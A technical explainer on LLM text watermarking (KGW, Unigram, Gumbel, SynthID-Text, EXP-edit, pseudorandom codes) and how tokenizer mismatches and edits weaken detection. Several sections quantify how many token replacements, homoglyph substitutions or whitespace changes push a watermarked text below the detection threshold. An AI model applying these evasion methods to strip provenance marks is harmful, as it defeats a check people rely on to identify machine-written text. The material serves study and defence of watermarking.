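# How changes in tokenization affect the detection of watermarked AI text

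## Why a text watermark depends on how the text is split into tokens

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that the operator of a language model adds to the model's output. Readers can't notice it, but anyone with the secret key can measure it as evidence that a passage came from that model. Most current schemes add the pattern as the model writes, by biasing its choice among acceptable continuations. According to Wang and Li (2026), Gemini and Claude both carry watermarks of this type. *ByteMark*, their paper, proposes keying the watermark to the bytes of the text rather than its tokens.

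A language model writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and identifies each one by a number in a fixed vocabulary. The secret rule behind most watermarks takes these numbers as input. Published text contains only characters, so a detector has to split it into tokens again before it can apply the rule. The detector recovers the watermark's pattern where its split matches the model's, but where the two differ, it applies the rule to the wrong numbers and gets noise.

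### Tokens and the canonical split

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens. For example, *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) divides "Hello, world!" into four tokens: "Hello", the comma, "world" with the space before it, and the exclamation mark. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, with 32,000 in the first LLaMA models and 50,257 in GPT-2.

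Most language models today build their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in two stages. To learn a vocabulary, the algorithm breaks a large body of text into single bytes, then repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new token, recording the merges in order. To encode a new string, the tokenizer breaks it into bytes and applies those merges in the same order. The procedure has no randomness, so a given string always produces the same token list, called its canonical tokenization.

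Many other lists of tokens spell the same string. The word "cat" with a leading space could be one token, or a space followed by "cat", or a space and "c" followed by "at", and the number of alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text. The canonical list is not always the one a person would guess. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) gives examples from GPT-2's tokenizer. The pieces "th" (number 400) and "e" (number 68) spell "the", whose canonical form is the single token 1169. But "Thing" without a leading space becomes "T" and "hing", although the vocabulary also contains "Th" and "ing", because BPE follows the order of its merges and does not look for the longest match.

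Every model family trains its own tokenizer, and these disagree even about common words. Wang and Li ran the same words, each with a leading space, through six of them:

| Tokenizer | "watermark" | Token numbers | "paraphrase" | Token numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | watermark | 88006 | paraph · rase | 62230, 10632 |
| Pythia | waterm · ark | 37385, 782 | par · aphr · ase | 1061, 24596, 511 |
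| OpenLLaMA | water · mark | 1536, 3630 | par · aphr · ase | 1302, 29486, 542 |
| GPT-Neo | water · mark | 1660, 4102 | paraph · rase | 38624, 22789 |
| OPT | water · mark | 514, 6920 | paraph · rase | 40127, 34338 |
| TinyLlama | wat · erm · ark | 16699, 837, 935 | par · ap · hr · ase | 610, 481, 1092, 559 |

GPT-Neo and OPT split both words in the same places but number the pieces differently. The word "model" is a single token in all six tokenizers, and each gives it a different number. So splitting text in the same places is not enough for a watermark whose rule uses token numbers. Such a rule treats 1660 and 514 as unrelated inputs, even though both represent "water".

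### A green-list watermark, step by step

The scheme that most later work builds on or compares itself with comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, and usually goes by the abbreviation KGW. It needs a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. The same input always gives the same number, and an input that differs in the slightest gives an unrelated one. To write the token at position t, the watermarked model goes through these steps:

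1. The model reads the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit.
2. The watermarking code hashes the numbers of the previous h tokens together with the secret key, and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The number h is the context width.
3. The generator divides the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
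4. The code adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. It then converts the logits to probabilities in the usual way and samples the next token.

With δ = 2, a green token's weight rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the model had no preference among its tokens and γ were 0.5, this would raise the chance of a green choice from 50% to 88%. If the model is almost certain of the next token, as it is of "Obama" after "Barack", the bonus has almost no effect. This is deliberate, because a stricter version that forbids red tokens outright would sometimes forbid "Obama". The small effect also means predictable text carries little signal. The watermarked texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues failed to detect were typically near-copies of memorised passages, or templated material such as lists of dates and times.

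Detection does not need the language model. The detector tokenizes the text, and at each position it hashes the preceding h tokens with the key, rebuilds the green list that the generator would have used there, and checks whether the token is on it. Call the number of scored tokens T and the number of green ones G. Text written without knowledge of the key should contain about γT green tokens, with a variance of Tγ(1 − γ), so the detector reports how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation:

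z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance alone would give 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the detector counts 150, that is 50 more than expected, so z = 50 / 7.07 = 7.07. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly used a threshold of z = 4, which a passage of this length passes if it has at least 129 green tokens. They generated texts of this length with the model OPT-1.3B, using γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. These texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them passed.

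A repeated phrase is scored the same way each time, so a human text that happens to repeat a green pair many times could get a high score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each distinct run of h + 1 tokens only once.

The detector uses each token number in two ways. It checks the number against the green list at that position, and it feeds the number into the hash that sets the green lists for the next h positions. If the detector's split puts a different token there, both the check and the later green lists are wrong. Each affected check then comes up green with probability γ, whatever the model did. In the example above, suppose 20 of the 200 positions lose their signal this way. Each had a 75% chance of being green and now has a 50% chance, so the expected count drops from 150 to 145 and z from 7.07 to 6.36. If all 200 positions lose their signal, the expected z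 is zero, however strongly the model marked the text.

A larger h makes the green lists harder to work out from samples of the model's output. With h = 1, an attacker who can query the detector often enough could reconstruct many of them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues judge this brute-force approach ineffective once h is much larger. However, a larger h also means that each token influences the scores of more of its neighbours. They suggest an h of 2 or 3 for the plain version of the rule.

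### Unigram, Gumbel sampling and SynthID-Text

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) describes Unigram, the simplest variant, which hashes no text. The key determines one green list that the model favours at every position, which amounts to KGW with h = 0. The bonus δ and the z-score stay the same. Because a token's colour no longer depends on its neighbours, changing a token affects only its own score, and shuffling the tokens leaves the count unchanged. Unigram still depends on tokenization because the list contains token numbers from one vocabulary. If a model writes "watermark" as one token and the detector splits it into "water" and "mark", the detector checks two tokens the model did not choose. A fixed list is also easier to learn by watching which tokens a model overuses. Zhao and colleagues accept that risk in exchange for robustness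 and suggest replacing the list occasionally.

Gumbel sampling, which Scott Aaronson proposed, uses pseudorandom numbers instead of a green list. At each step, a hash of the earlier tokens and the key produces a number U between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The model then writes the token with the largest value of log(U) / P, where P is the probability it gave that token. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and have U values of 0.9 and 0.4. They score −0.21 and −1.83, so the model writes the first. If the first has a probability of only 5% and the second 95%, they score −2.11 and −0.96, so the model writes the second. Averaged over the pseudorandom numbers, each token appears exactly as often as it would without a watermark, which is the method's appeal. The detector recomputes U for each token in the text and adds up −log(1 − U). In the example, 0.9 contributes 2.30 and 0.4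 contributes 0.51. Human text averages 1 per token, and watermarked text averages more. If the detector has the wrong token or the wrong earlier tokens, it computes a U that had nothing to do with the model's choice. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking for AI-generated content, mentions a variant that uses fixed randomness to make the watermark more robust.

SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's scheme, replaces the single draw with a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) tested a version in which a hash of the last four tokens and the key gives a seed. A second hash, of the seed, the tournament layer and a candidate token's number, gives that candidate a value of 0 or 1 in that layer. With three layers, the model samples eight candidates from its own distribution, possibly with repeats, and pairs them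 off. The candidate with the higher first-layer value in each pair survives, with ties broken at random. The four survivors then compete on their second-layer values and the last two on their third-layer values, and the winner becomes the next token. Most of the experiments used 30 layers. The detector averages the values over all tokens and layers, and the average should be near 0.5 for unwatermarked text and higher for watermarked text. As in KGW, a token's number affects both its own score and, as context, the scores of the tokens after it, here the next four.

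### How to read a detection rate

A detector flags a text as watermarked when its score exceeds a threshold. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of unwatermarked texts that it flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of watermarked texts that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so a TPR is hard to interpret without the corresponding FPR. Published results use very different thresholds. In theory, a threshold of z = 4 gives an FPR of about 3 in 100,000. Dathathri and colleagues, like Wang and Li, report TPRs at an FPR of 1%, which corresponds to a threshold of only about 2.3 if the score is normally distributed. A university that ran 10,000 human-written essays through a detector would wrongly flag about 100 of them at an FPR of 1%, and most likely none at z = 4.

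The theoretical figure is an approximation. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that the z-test flags more unwatermarked text in practice than its formula implies. An exact binomial test exists, but it is strictly valid only if the key determines each token's colour independently instead of fixing the green list at exactly γ of the vocabulary. Setting the threshold on a pool of real human text, as Wang and Li did, avoids this problem as long as the pool resembles the texts the detector will be used on.

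If the model's tokenizer is unknown, a detector might try several, but this also increases false positives. Wang and Li ran KGW detection on human text with six tokenizers, each at an FPR of 1%, and flagged a text if any of the six tests was positive. The combined FPR was 5.8%, almost exactly what six independent tests would give. A stricter threshold for each tokenizer brings the rate back down but also lowers the TPR somewhat.

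Many papers report neither rate and instead give the AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it can mislead for the same reason. Suppose that unwatermarked texts have z-scores spread normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that watermarked texts have the same spread around 7.07. The AUC is then practically 1, and 99.9% of watermarked texts pass a threshold of 4. If a change to the tokens lowers the watermarked average to 3, the AUC falls only to 0.98, but the TPR at z = 4 falls to 16%. The AUC stays high because a score of 3 is still above that of nearly every unwatermarked text, whereas a threshold of 4 is so strict that only about one unwatermarked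 text in 30,000 passes it.

Real scores can also fall close to the threshold. With a weak bias (δ = 1, γ = 0.5), Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 76.7% of their 200-token texts at z = 4 and 50.4% at z = 5, so about a quarter of the texts scored between 4 and 5. At that length, one unit of z is about seven green tokens. If a change in the split reduced each text's green count by seven, a strong watermark would still be easy to detect, but many of these weakly watermarked texts would fall below the threshold.

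### What can make the two splits differ

Since a tokenizer is deterministic, a detector that receives only text always works from that text's canonical split. Dividing a watermarked passage into different tokens is therefore not in itself an attack on the watermark, because the tokens join back into the same string and the detector's tokenizer splits it as before. Re-splitting does matter when someone feeds token numbers, rather than text, directly into a model. Zheng and colleagues did this with prompts and found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its benchmark performance on randomly split input.

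The mismatch can also start with the model, even if nobody alters the text. A model picks tokens one at a time, so it can spell a word with different tokens from the ones its tokenizer would produce for the same text. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (Yan and Murawaki, 2025) gives an example in which the model generates "no" (with its leading space) and then "body". The detector's tokenizer turns the published word "nobody" into a single token, so the detector scores one position instead of two, and the next token has a different context. This seldom happens. In the three models that Yan and Murawaki examined, inconsistent tokens made up well under 1% of the total.

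The effect of a tokenization mismatch depends on the type of detector. A detector that counts green tokens loses a few positions out of hundreds. *Look It Up* (2026) describes a scheme that hides a message in the text, one bit per token. In that scheme, a single extra or missing token shifts every later bit out of place. Decoders that rely on strict alignment then typically fail completely, while one that allows for insertions and deletions performs only slightly worse.

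A detector may also use the wrong tokenizer. The string is intact and both splits are canonical for their own tokenizers, but the mismatch affects nearly every token instead of a rare one. Wang and Li argue that this is usual outside the laboratory. An instructor with a suspicious essay, or a curator filtering training data, does not know which model wrote the text, if any did. For some closed models, the tokenizer may not even be public.

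Finally, the characters themselves may have changed, through a typing error, a file conversion or a deliberate edit. Some of these changes are invisible to a reader. For example, a letter may be replaced by a homoglyph, a character that looks like another but has a different code, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "a". Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that "Lighthouse", normally two tokens, becomes nine when Cyrillic look-alikes replace two of its letters. The tokenizer can no longer apply its usual merges, so it splits the word into smaller pieces.

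BPE tokens do not run across the spaces between words, so the new split normally stays inside the altered word. Edits to white space are an exception. In another example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, replacing a line break with a space changes how the tokenizer splits the name that follows. Even when the new split stays inside one word, it damages the scores of later tokens, because those scores depend on the hashed context. With a context of four tokens, as in SynthID-Text, the altered "Lighthouse" spoils its own score and those of the next four tokens. Thirteen positions without evidence replace six that carried it, and the seven extra positions also lengthen the text over which the detector averages.

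## What theory predicts about edits, insertions and deletions

A single edit can spoil the score at several positions. *Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the number of positions affected the attack range.

Suppose someone replaces the token at position t with another single token. The detector checks the wrong token at t and rebuilds the wrong green lists at positions t + 1 to t + h, because the context it hashes there includes the replacement. The edit therefore disturbs h + 1 positions, which is one for Unigram, two for KGW with h = 1, and five with a context of four tokens, as in SynthID-Text.

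A character edit usually disturbs more positions, because the tokenizer breaks the altered word into pieces. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a look-alike character (a homoglyph) replaces one "t" in "letter", and the tokenizer splits the word into "le", the homoglyph and "ter". The model generated none of these three tokens, and the h tokens after them have the wrong context, so the edit disturbs h + 3 positions. Homoglyphs commonly split a word into three or more pieces. Zhang and colleagues give two or more pieces for typing errors, deletions and insertions, and two to four for swapped letters.

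At h = 1, the character edit has an attack range of four and the token edit a range of two. But the character edit does less than twice the damage in Zhang and colleagues' illustration, which averages the scores of four tokens that each score 1. Replacing one token leaves two scores of 1 out of four, an average of 1/2. A character edit that splits one token into three leaves two scores of 1 out of six, an average of 1/3. Both edits reduce two of the original scores to 0, and the character edit lowers the average further by adding two more tokens that score 0.

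### A worked model

The 200-token example from the previous section shows the effect of those extra positions. With γ = 0.5 and 75% of tokens green, the expected count is 150 green tokens, which gives z = 7.07 against a threshold of 4. We assume that the edits are far enough apart that their ranges don't overlap, and that each disturbed position has a 50% chance of being green.

Each intact position contributes 0.25 green tokens more than chance would. After k edits, 200 − k(h + 1) intact positions remain, whichever kind of edit it was. If each edit turns one token into j tokens, the text grows to 200 + k(j − 1) positions. The expected score is then

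z = 0.25 × (200 − k(h + 1)) / (0.5 × √(200 + k(j − 1)))

The number of pieces, j, appears only under the square root. The table gives the smallest number of edits that brings the expected score below 4.

| Context width h | Token replaced (j = 1) | Token split in two (j = 2) | Token split in three (j = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 87 | 69 | 58 |
| 1 | 44 | 39 | 35 |
| 4 | 18 | 17 | 16 |

At h = 1, 35 edits leave 130 intact positions whether they replace tokens or split them in three, and those positions contribute 32.5 green tokens above chance. If the edits replace tokens, the text still has 200 positions and a standard deviation of 7.07, so z = 4.60 and the watermark is detected. If they split tokens, the text has 270 positions and a standard deviation of 8.22, so z = 3.96 and the watermark is not detected. Splitting doubles the attack range but reduces the number of edits needed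 by only a fifth, from 44 to 35. At h = 4, the range is seven for splitting and five for replacement, and the number of edits needed falls from 18 to 16. Dilution matters most for a fixed list, where each edit destroys only one good position, but even there a threefold difference in range reduces the number of edits by just a third.

The advantage also shrinks as texts get longer. With 1,000 tokens and h = 4, replacing 150 tokens or splitting 143 brings the text below the threshold. By that point, so few intact positions are left that destroying a few more matters more than diluting them.

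Context width affects the tolerable edit rate much more than the kind of edit does. For replaced tokens, k(h + 1) has to reach about 87, so the tolerable edit rate is proportional to 1/(h + 1): about 43% at h = 0, 22% at h = 1 and 9% at h = 4. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, find the same dependence for hash-based watermarks in general, where a scheme that hashes the last ℓ symbols tolerates an error rate of roughly 1/ℓ. They also show that a small ℓ can expose the watermark, because with binary symbols, contexts start to repeat after about 2^(ℓ/2) samples, and the repeats leave correlations that an outsider could notice.

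The model underestimates how many edits are needed when they are placed at random, because some of them overlap. At an edit rate of p, a position then survives with probability (1 − p)^(h + 1), and the editor must replace about 50 tokens instead of 44 at h = 1, and 22 instead of 18 at h = 4. At all of these counts, the average text is at the threshold, so about half of individual texts would still pass it.

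The assumption that disturbed positions are at chance is less reliable for a fixed green list. If every edit introduces the same look-alike character, its token is green every time or red every time. With 58 edits, that moves the green count 29 tokens above or below its expected value and changes z by more than three. Zhang and colleagues still found, as predicted, that character edits generally lowered detection more than token edits at the same edit rate. Token splitting would not affect this calculation for a rule keyed to bytes, because its detector doesn't use tokens.

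### Aligning the text with a key sequence

The factor of h + 1 comes from hashing the context. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) presents a scheme that doesn't hash the context. The provider and the detector share a long sequence of random elements. The model uses one element for each token, in order, starting from a random place in the sequence for each response. In the strongest version, EXP, each element holds a random number for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks a token by the Gumbel sampling rule. Changing a token therefore affects only its own score, as with Unigram.

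Insertions cause a different problem. If someone inserts a token near the beginning, every later token is one place away from its element in the key sequence. A detector that compares the two place by place would get noise for the rest of the text. EXP-edit, the version built for this case, uses edit distance, which measures how cheaply one sequence can be matched to another when either may skip an element. At each step the detector has three options:

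- It can pair the next token with the next key element, at a cost that is low if they fit.
- It can skip a key element, for a fixed penalty.
- It can skip a token, for the same penalty.

Dynamic programming finds the combination of matches and skips with the lowest total score. Kuditipudi and colleagues tuned the skip penalty for EXP-edit and set it to zero. If a character edit turns one token into three, the detector can skip the extra tokens and realign at the next intact token.

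The tests used OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B to continue news text, with a key sequence of 256 elements. EXP-edit reliably detected 35-token passages at a p-value of 0.01 or less after random edits to 40% to 50% of the tokens. Plain EXP was about as robust to substitutions but much less robust to insertions and deletions. All of these edits replaced, added or removed whole tokens.

Alignment takes a lot of computation, which grows as m × n × k² for a text of m tokens, a key sequence of n elements and blocks of k tokens. A 1,000-token document with n = 256 and k = 50 needs on the order of 640 million steps for one score. To turn the score into a p-value, the basic procedure recomputes it with many new random keys and counts how often they fit the text as well as the real key does. With 5,000 new keys, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002, well above the 3 in 100,000 of a z = 4 threshold.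 *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (2024) cites this permutation test as a limit on the scheme's detection power.

A short key sequence reduces the detector's computation but restricts what the model can write. Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, point out that the starting position in the sequence determines the whole response to a given prompt. A sequence of 256 elements therefore allows at most 256 different responses to that prompt, and one would expect a repeat after about 16 requests. A longer sequence fixes this, but the detector's computation grows in proportion to the length.

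The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. Kuditipudi and colleagues proved their bounds for ITS, a related version that draws tokens by inverse transform sampling. For substitutions, the bound on the p-value falls exponentially with length as long as a constant share of unpredictable tokens survives. For insertions and deletions, the bound no longer guarantees anything once the edit rate exceeds roughly 1/log k, where k is the block length, so the tolerated rate shrinks as the blocks get longer.

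In this theorem, an edit is the insertion or deletion of one token. Replacing a token therefore counts as two edits, and changing a character so that one token becomes three counts as four (one deletion and three insertions).

### Why predictable text is hard to mark

The bounds depend on what Kuditipudi and colleagues call watermark potential, α, which is one minus the average probability that the model gave to the tokens it wrote. If every token had a probability of 1, α would be 0. For unedited text in a single block, the bound on the p-value is about 2n × exp(−kα²/288). OPT-1.3B averaged α = 0.67 on the news prompts. At that value, with a key sequence as long as the text, the bound doesn't fall to 0.01 until the text has more than 9,000 tokens. The formula therefore can't predict the length needed in practice, and Kuditipudi and colleagues offer it mainly for intuition.

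It does show how strongly detection depends on α. Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model, had an average α of only 0.28. Because the exponent contains α², Alpaca's text needs nearly six times as many tokens as OPT's to reach the same exponent. In a test on 200 instructions, Alpaca's responses had a median length of around 100 tokens, and EXP-edit detected about 25% of them at a p-value of 0.01 or less. Both EXP-edit and KGW tended to give p-values close to zero once α multiplied by the number of tokens exceeded about 60. Text with OPT's average α reaches that value in 90 tokens. Text with Alpaca's average α would need 214, but the test capped responses at 200.

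KGW with δ = 2 did noticeably better on Alpaca's responses. Kuditipudi and colleagues attribute this largely to KGW's bias, which makes the model write less predictable text. EXP-edit can't do this because it keeps the model's original distribution. They also prove that no watermark with this property, whatever key it uses, can make text distinguishable from the model's ordinary text if the model is nearly certain of each token.

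### Turning tokens into bits

A stricter requirement is that nobody without the key should be able to tell the watermarked model from the original, even after many queries. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) call such a watermark undetectable and construct one in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. Their scheme writes each token as a fixed-length string of bits, so the model chooses between 0 and 1 at each step. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) encodes tokens the same way, with the number of bits equal to log₂ of the vocabulary size, rounded up, which is 16 for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. The model can then use a pseudorandom number to make each choice, writing 1 if the number is below the probability of a 1.

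The watermarking code tracks the text's empirical entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model would write exactly that text. This measures how many random bits went into choosing the text. Once the entropy is high enough, the code uses the output so far as a seed for marking what follows. Two responses are then very unlikely to share a seed, but the seed works like a very wide hash context. Kuditipudi and colleagues observe that replacing any token in one block destroys the watermark in the next.

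The guarantee therefore covers unmodified stretches of text. According to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), a stretch of length ℓ is detectable if its empirical entropy is at least (8/ln 2) × λ√ℓ. The security parameter λ controls how small the failure probabilities are. With one bit of entropy per token and a modest λ of 20, the guarantee requires about 53,000 consecutive tokens, even if ℓ counts tokens rather than bits.

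A single changed letter interrupts such a stretch just as a replaced token does, so the guarantee depends on the longest gap between edits, not the number of edits. In *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass conclude that a scheme of this kind can't tolerate any constant rate of random edits.

### Pseudorandom codes

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some symbols are wrong. This redundancy normally leaves a visible structure, but Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes, whose codewords look random to anyone without the key. To watermark a text, the provider generates a fresh codeword and uses it in place of some of the model's randomness. The detector extracts an approximate copy of the codeword from the text and tries to decode it.

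Mazor and colleagues describe a simple way to do this with one bit per token. The key assigns a bit to every token in the vocabulary. At each position, the watermarking algorithm draws two candidate tokens from the model's distribution. If their bits differ, it keeps the candidate that matches the next bit of the codeword. If their bits agree, it keeps either one at random. Suppose two tokens with different bits each have a probability of 50%. The two draws differ half the time, and the kept token then always matches. The rest of the time it has a 50% chance of matching, so the overall match rate is 75%. If a single token has a probability of 100%, the match rate is 50% and the position carries no signal.

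Christ and Gunn's code has a set of secret parity checks. Each check is a group of t positions whose bits add up to an even number in the noise-free code. If errors flip each bit with probability p, a check still holds with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2. With t = 10 and 10% errors, this is 55.4%. Out of 10,000 independent checks, about 5,540 would hold on average, which is more than ten standard deviations above the 5,000 expected by chance.

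But the embedding itself causes errors. At the 25% mismatch rate from the example above, the share of checks that hold drops to 50.05%, and reaching z = 4 would take about 17 million checks. Checks on three positions would still hold 56% of the time, but an attacker can find them more easily. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker can recover checks of size three by trying all n³ or so combinations.

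In principle, the code can be made to withstand any constant rate of substitutions below one half. Christ and Gunn also extend it to random deletions, under an extra assumption that roughly amounts to the text having few repeated words. Their theorems don't cover insertions, but a character edit that splits a token adds tokens. Splitting one token into three replaces one bit with three in the one-bit-per-token version, and 16 bits with 48 in the 16-bit encoding. In the 16-bit encoding these changes are all in one place, whereas the theorem for random errors assumes that errors affect each bit independently.

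Mazor and colleagues raise a similar objection even for ordinary token replacements, since changing one token alters a whole block of related bits. A variable-length encoding makes the problem worse, because a single flipped bit can change how every later token decodes.

### Codes that survive insertions

Golowich and Moitra avoid the problem of shifting positions by ignoring order. Their code uses a large alphabet in which each symbol stands for a position in an underlying binary codeword. If the symbol appears anywhere in the text, the detector reads a 1 at that position, and otherwise a 0.

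The codeword 10110010, for example, has ones at positions 1, 3, 4 and 7. A text represents it by containing the symbols 1, 3, 4 and 7 in any order. If someone inserts a 6, the detector reads 10110110, which has one wrong bit. If someone deletes the 3, it reads 10010010, which also has one wrong bit. A substitution changes at most two bits. The other bits stay in place after any of these edits, so a code that tolerates bit substitutions can recover the codeword. The full construction gives each position several symbols, which lets it withstand more edits.

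The resulting watermark tolerates a constant fraction of token edits, including edits chosen by an adversary. A substitution counts as one edit, so a character edit that turns one token into three counts as three token edits (one substitution and two insertions), and one that turns a token into two counts as two. Golowich and Moitra explicitly treat errors from converting tokens to text and back as part of the adversary's edits, so the earlier example of "no" and "body" becoming "nobody" would count as two. A detector with the wrong tokenizer would register edits almost everywhere, far more than the theorem allows.

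The tolerated fraction is proportional to α², where α is now the entropy rate, meaning the text's entropy as a share of the maximum possible for its vocabulary. Christ, Golowich and colleagues estimate that realistic text has about one bit of entropy per word. If the same held per token, α would be about 0.06 for GPT-2, whose vocabulary allows at most 15.6 bits per token, and α² would be about 0.004. The tolerated fraction would be that value multiplied by a small constant.

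The theorem also requires a very large vocabulary of at least (8q/α)^(2/α) tokens, where q is the number of symbols in the code and α is somewhat below the text's entropy rate. Even a two-symbol code at α = 1/2 would need over a million tokens, about twenty times as many as GPT-2 has. Golowich and Moitra acknowledge this limitation and suggest grouping consecutive tokens into larger units. But if the groups are counted off from the start of the text, one inserted token shifts all the later groups, and the code was meant to handle such insertions.

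A newer construction by Christ, Golowich and colleagues uses a binary alphabet and survives a constant rate of edits even if the adversary knows the detection key. It relies on a new conjecture about permuted codewords, which they show would follow from an assumption already used elsewhere in cryptography. The guaranteed edit rate is on the order of α⁷, where α is the entropy per symbol, so it falls very quickly as entropy decreases. If one bit of entropy is spread over a 16-bit token, α is 1/16 and the guaranteed rate is about one edit in 270 million bits, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

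Mazor and colleagues get a better rate from the same code by assigning one bit to each token instead of expanding it. If a fraction δ of the tokens have at least one bit of entropy, their watermark tolerates a rate of token edits on the order of δ⁴. Ignoring constants again, this is 6% for δ = 1/2 and 0.4% for δ = 1/4. Their edit distance counts only insertions and deletions, so a character edit that splits one token into three counts as four edits, one deletion and three insertions. A 6% limit would therefore allow such character edits to about 1.5% of the tokens.

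These are worst-case guarantees, so a practical detector may well tolerate more edits than they cover. But they all count changes in the token list, or in bits derived from it, and the number of changes caused by altering one letter depends on the tokenizer. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' "Lighthouse" example, two look-alike letters turn two tokens into nine, which would count as at least seven edits. If neither original token survives, the count is nine when a substitution is one edit, and 11 when only insertions and deletions are allowed.

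### The impossibility result and small edits

All of these guarantees hold only for a limited number of edits. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), by Zhang, Edelman and others (not the team that studied character edits), proves that no watermark can survive without such a limit. As Christ, Golowich and colleagues summarise it, the proof assumes that the adversary can turn any response into a uniformly random response of the same quality. A detector must rarely flag text that is unrelated to its key, and this random response is unrelated to the key, so it almost always escapes detection.

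In Christ and Gunn's account of the argument, the watermarked model gives an adversary some help in producing unwatermarked text, because finding a random good response is easier when starting from a good one. This answers the objection that someone who can write good responses unaided doesn't need the model. The adversary also needs a way to tell whether quality has been preserved, which Golowich and Moitra call a "quality oracle". They consider such attacks relatively resource-intensive, and aim their own scheme at people who edit honestly or with little effort, such as a student shortly before a deadline.

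The assumption also separates this result from the question of small edits. A random response of the same quality may not share a single sentence with the original, while mistyping a few letters or changing the white space produces a text close to the original. The theorem doesn't give the number of edits needed to get from a slightly edited text to a random response. With the edit-robust codes, detection can survive small edits, provided the text has enough entropy and the cryptographic assumptions hold.

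Mazor and colleagues give a counting argument that does apply to a limited number of edits. Suppose each token is "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. By changing up to half the tokens, an adversary can turn any sequence into any one of at least half of all possible sequences. A detector that flagged all of these would flag random sequences at least half the time, so no watermark on such text can guarantee detection after that many changes.

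The obstacle disappears when there are fewer changes. In a sequence of 200 such tokens, up to 18 substitutions can produce fewer than 2⁸⁵ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if the model could write 2⁸⁰ different watermarked responses, the sequences within 18 substitutions of any of them would make up less than one in ten billion of the total. The counting argument therefore does not rule out a detector that survives 18 substitutions, the number that brings the worked model below its threshold at h = 4. Detection fails in that model because the watermark hashes four tokens of context.

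## How often ordinary output is split differently on the way back

Even in unedited text, the detector's tokens can differ from the model's, as in the "nobody" example from Yan and Murawaki. They also measured how often this mismatch happens.

### Mismatch rates

Yan and Murawaki tested Llama-2 in English, Swallow in Japanese and Qwen2.5 in Chinese, each with about seven billion parameters. They had each model continue the first ten words (or ten characters) of web documents, generating 1,000 texts at each of five lengths. They then converted the tokens to text, tokenized it again and compared the two lists of tokens. The table gives the share of texts with at least one mismatch, followed by the share of tokens affected. A token counts as affected if no token in the other list covers exactly the same characters.

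| Tokens generated | Llama-2 (English) | Swallow (Japanese) | Qwen2.5 (Chinese) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 3.9% / 0.18% | 3.9% / 0.24% | 8.7% / 0.56% |
| 50 | 8.1% / 0.20% | 5.0% / 0.18% | 11.1% / 0.38% |
| 100 | 17.7% / 0.22% | 9.6% / 0.19% | 18.1% / 0.35% |
| 200 | 33.6% / 0.23% | 15.5% / 0.16% | 39.4% / 0.40% |
| 400 | 53.0% / 0.22% | 34.2% / 0.19% | 66.4% / 0.47% |

The share of texts containing a mismatch rises with length, while the share of mismatched tokens stays roughly level, as expected if every token has the same small chance of a mismatch. If the two halves of a 400-token Llama-2 text were independent, 55.9% of these texts would contain a mismatch, close to the measured 53.0%. By the same reasoning, about 87% of 1,000-token texts would contain one. But an affected 200-token text has on average only one or two mismatched tokens in each list.

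The risk per token is low because models train only on canonical token lists, the ones the tokenizer produces when it encodes text. Yan and Murawaki examined the 64 most likely candidate tokens at each step. Between 1.5% (Llama-2) and 4.0% (Qwen2.5) of these candidates would have caused a mismatch, but their combined probability was only 0.18% and 1.8%, respectively.

Providers charge by the token, so two users can pay different prices for the same sentence if the model splits it differently. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*. They asked models to translate, spell-check or rephrase short Wikipedia passages, 100 times per prompt. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the same German sentence once with 26 tokens and once with 28, because it split "südöstlichen" and "Brasilien"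 differently. On these tasks, 5% to 19% of the German outputs from a Llama and a Qwen model were non-canonical, meaning that tokenizing the text again would give different tokens. On mathematics problems in German, the rates were 22% and 29%.

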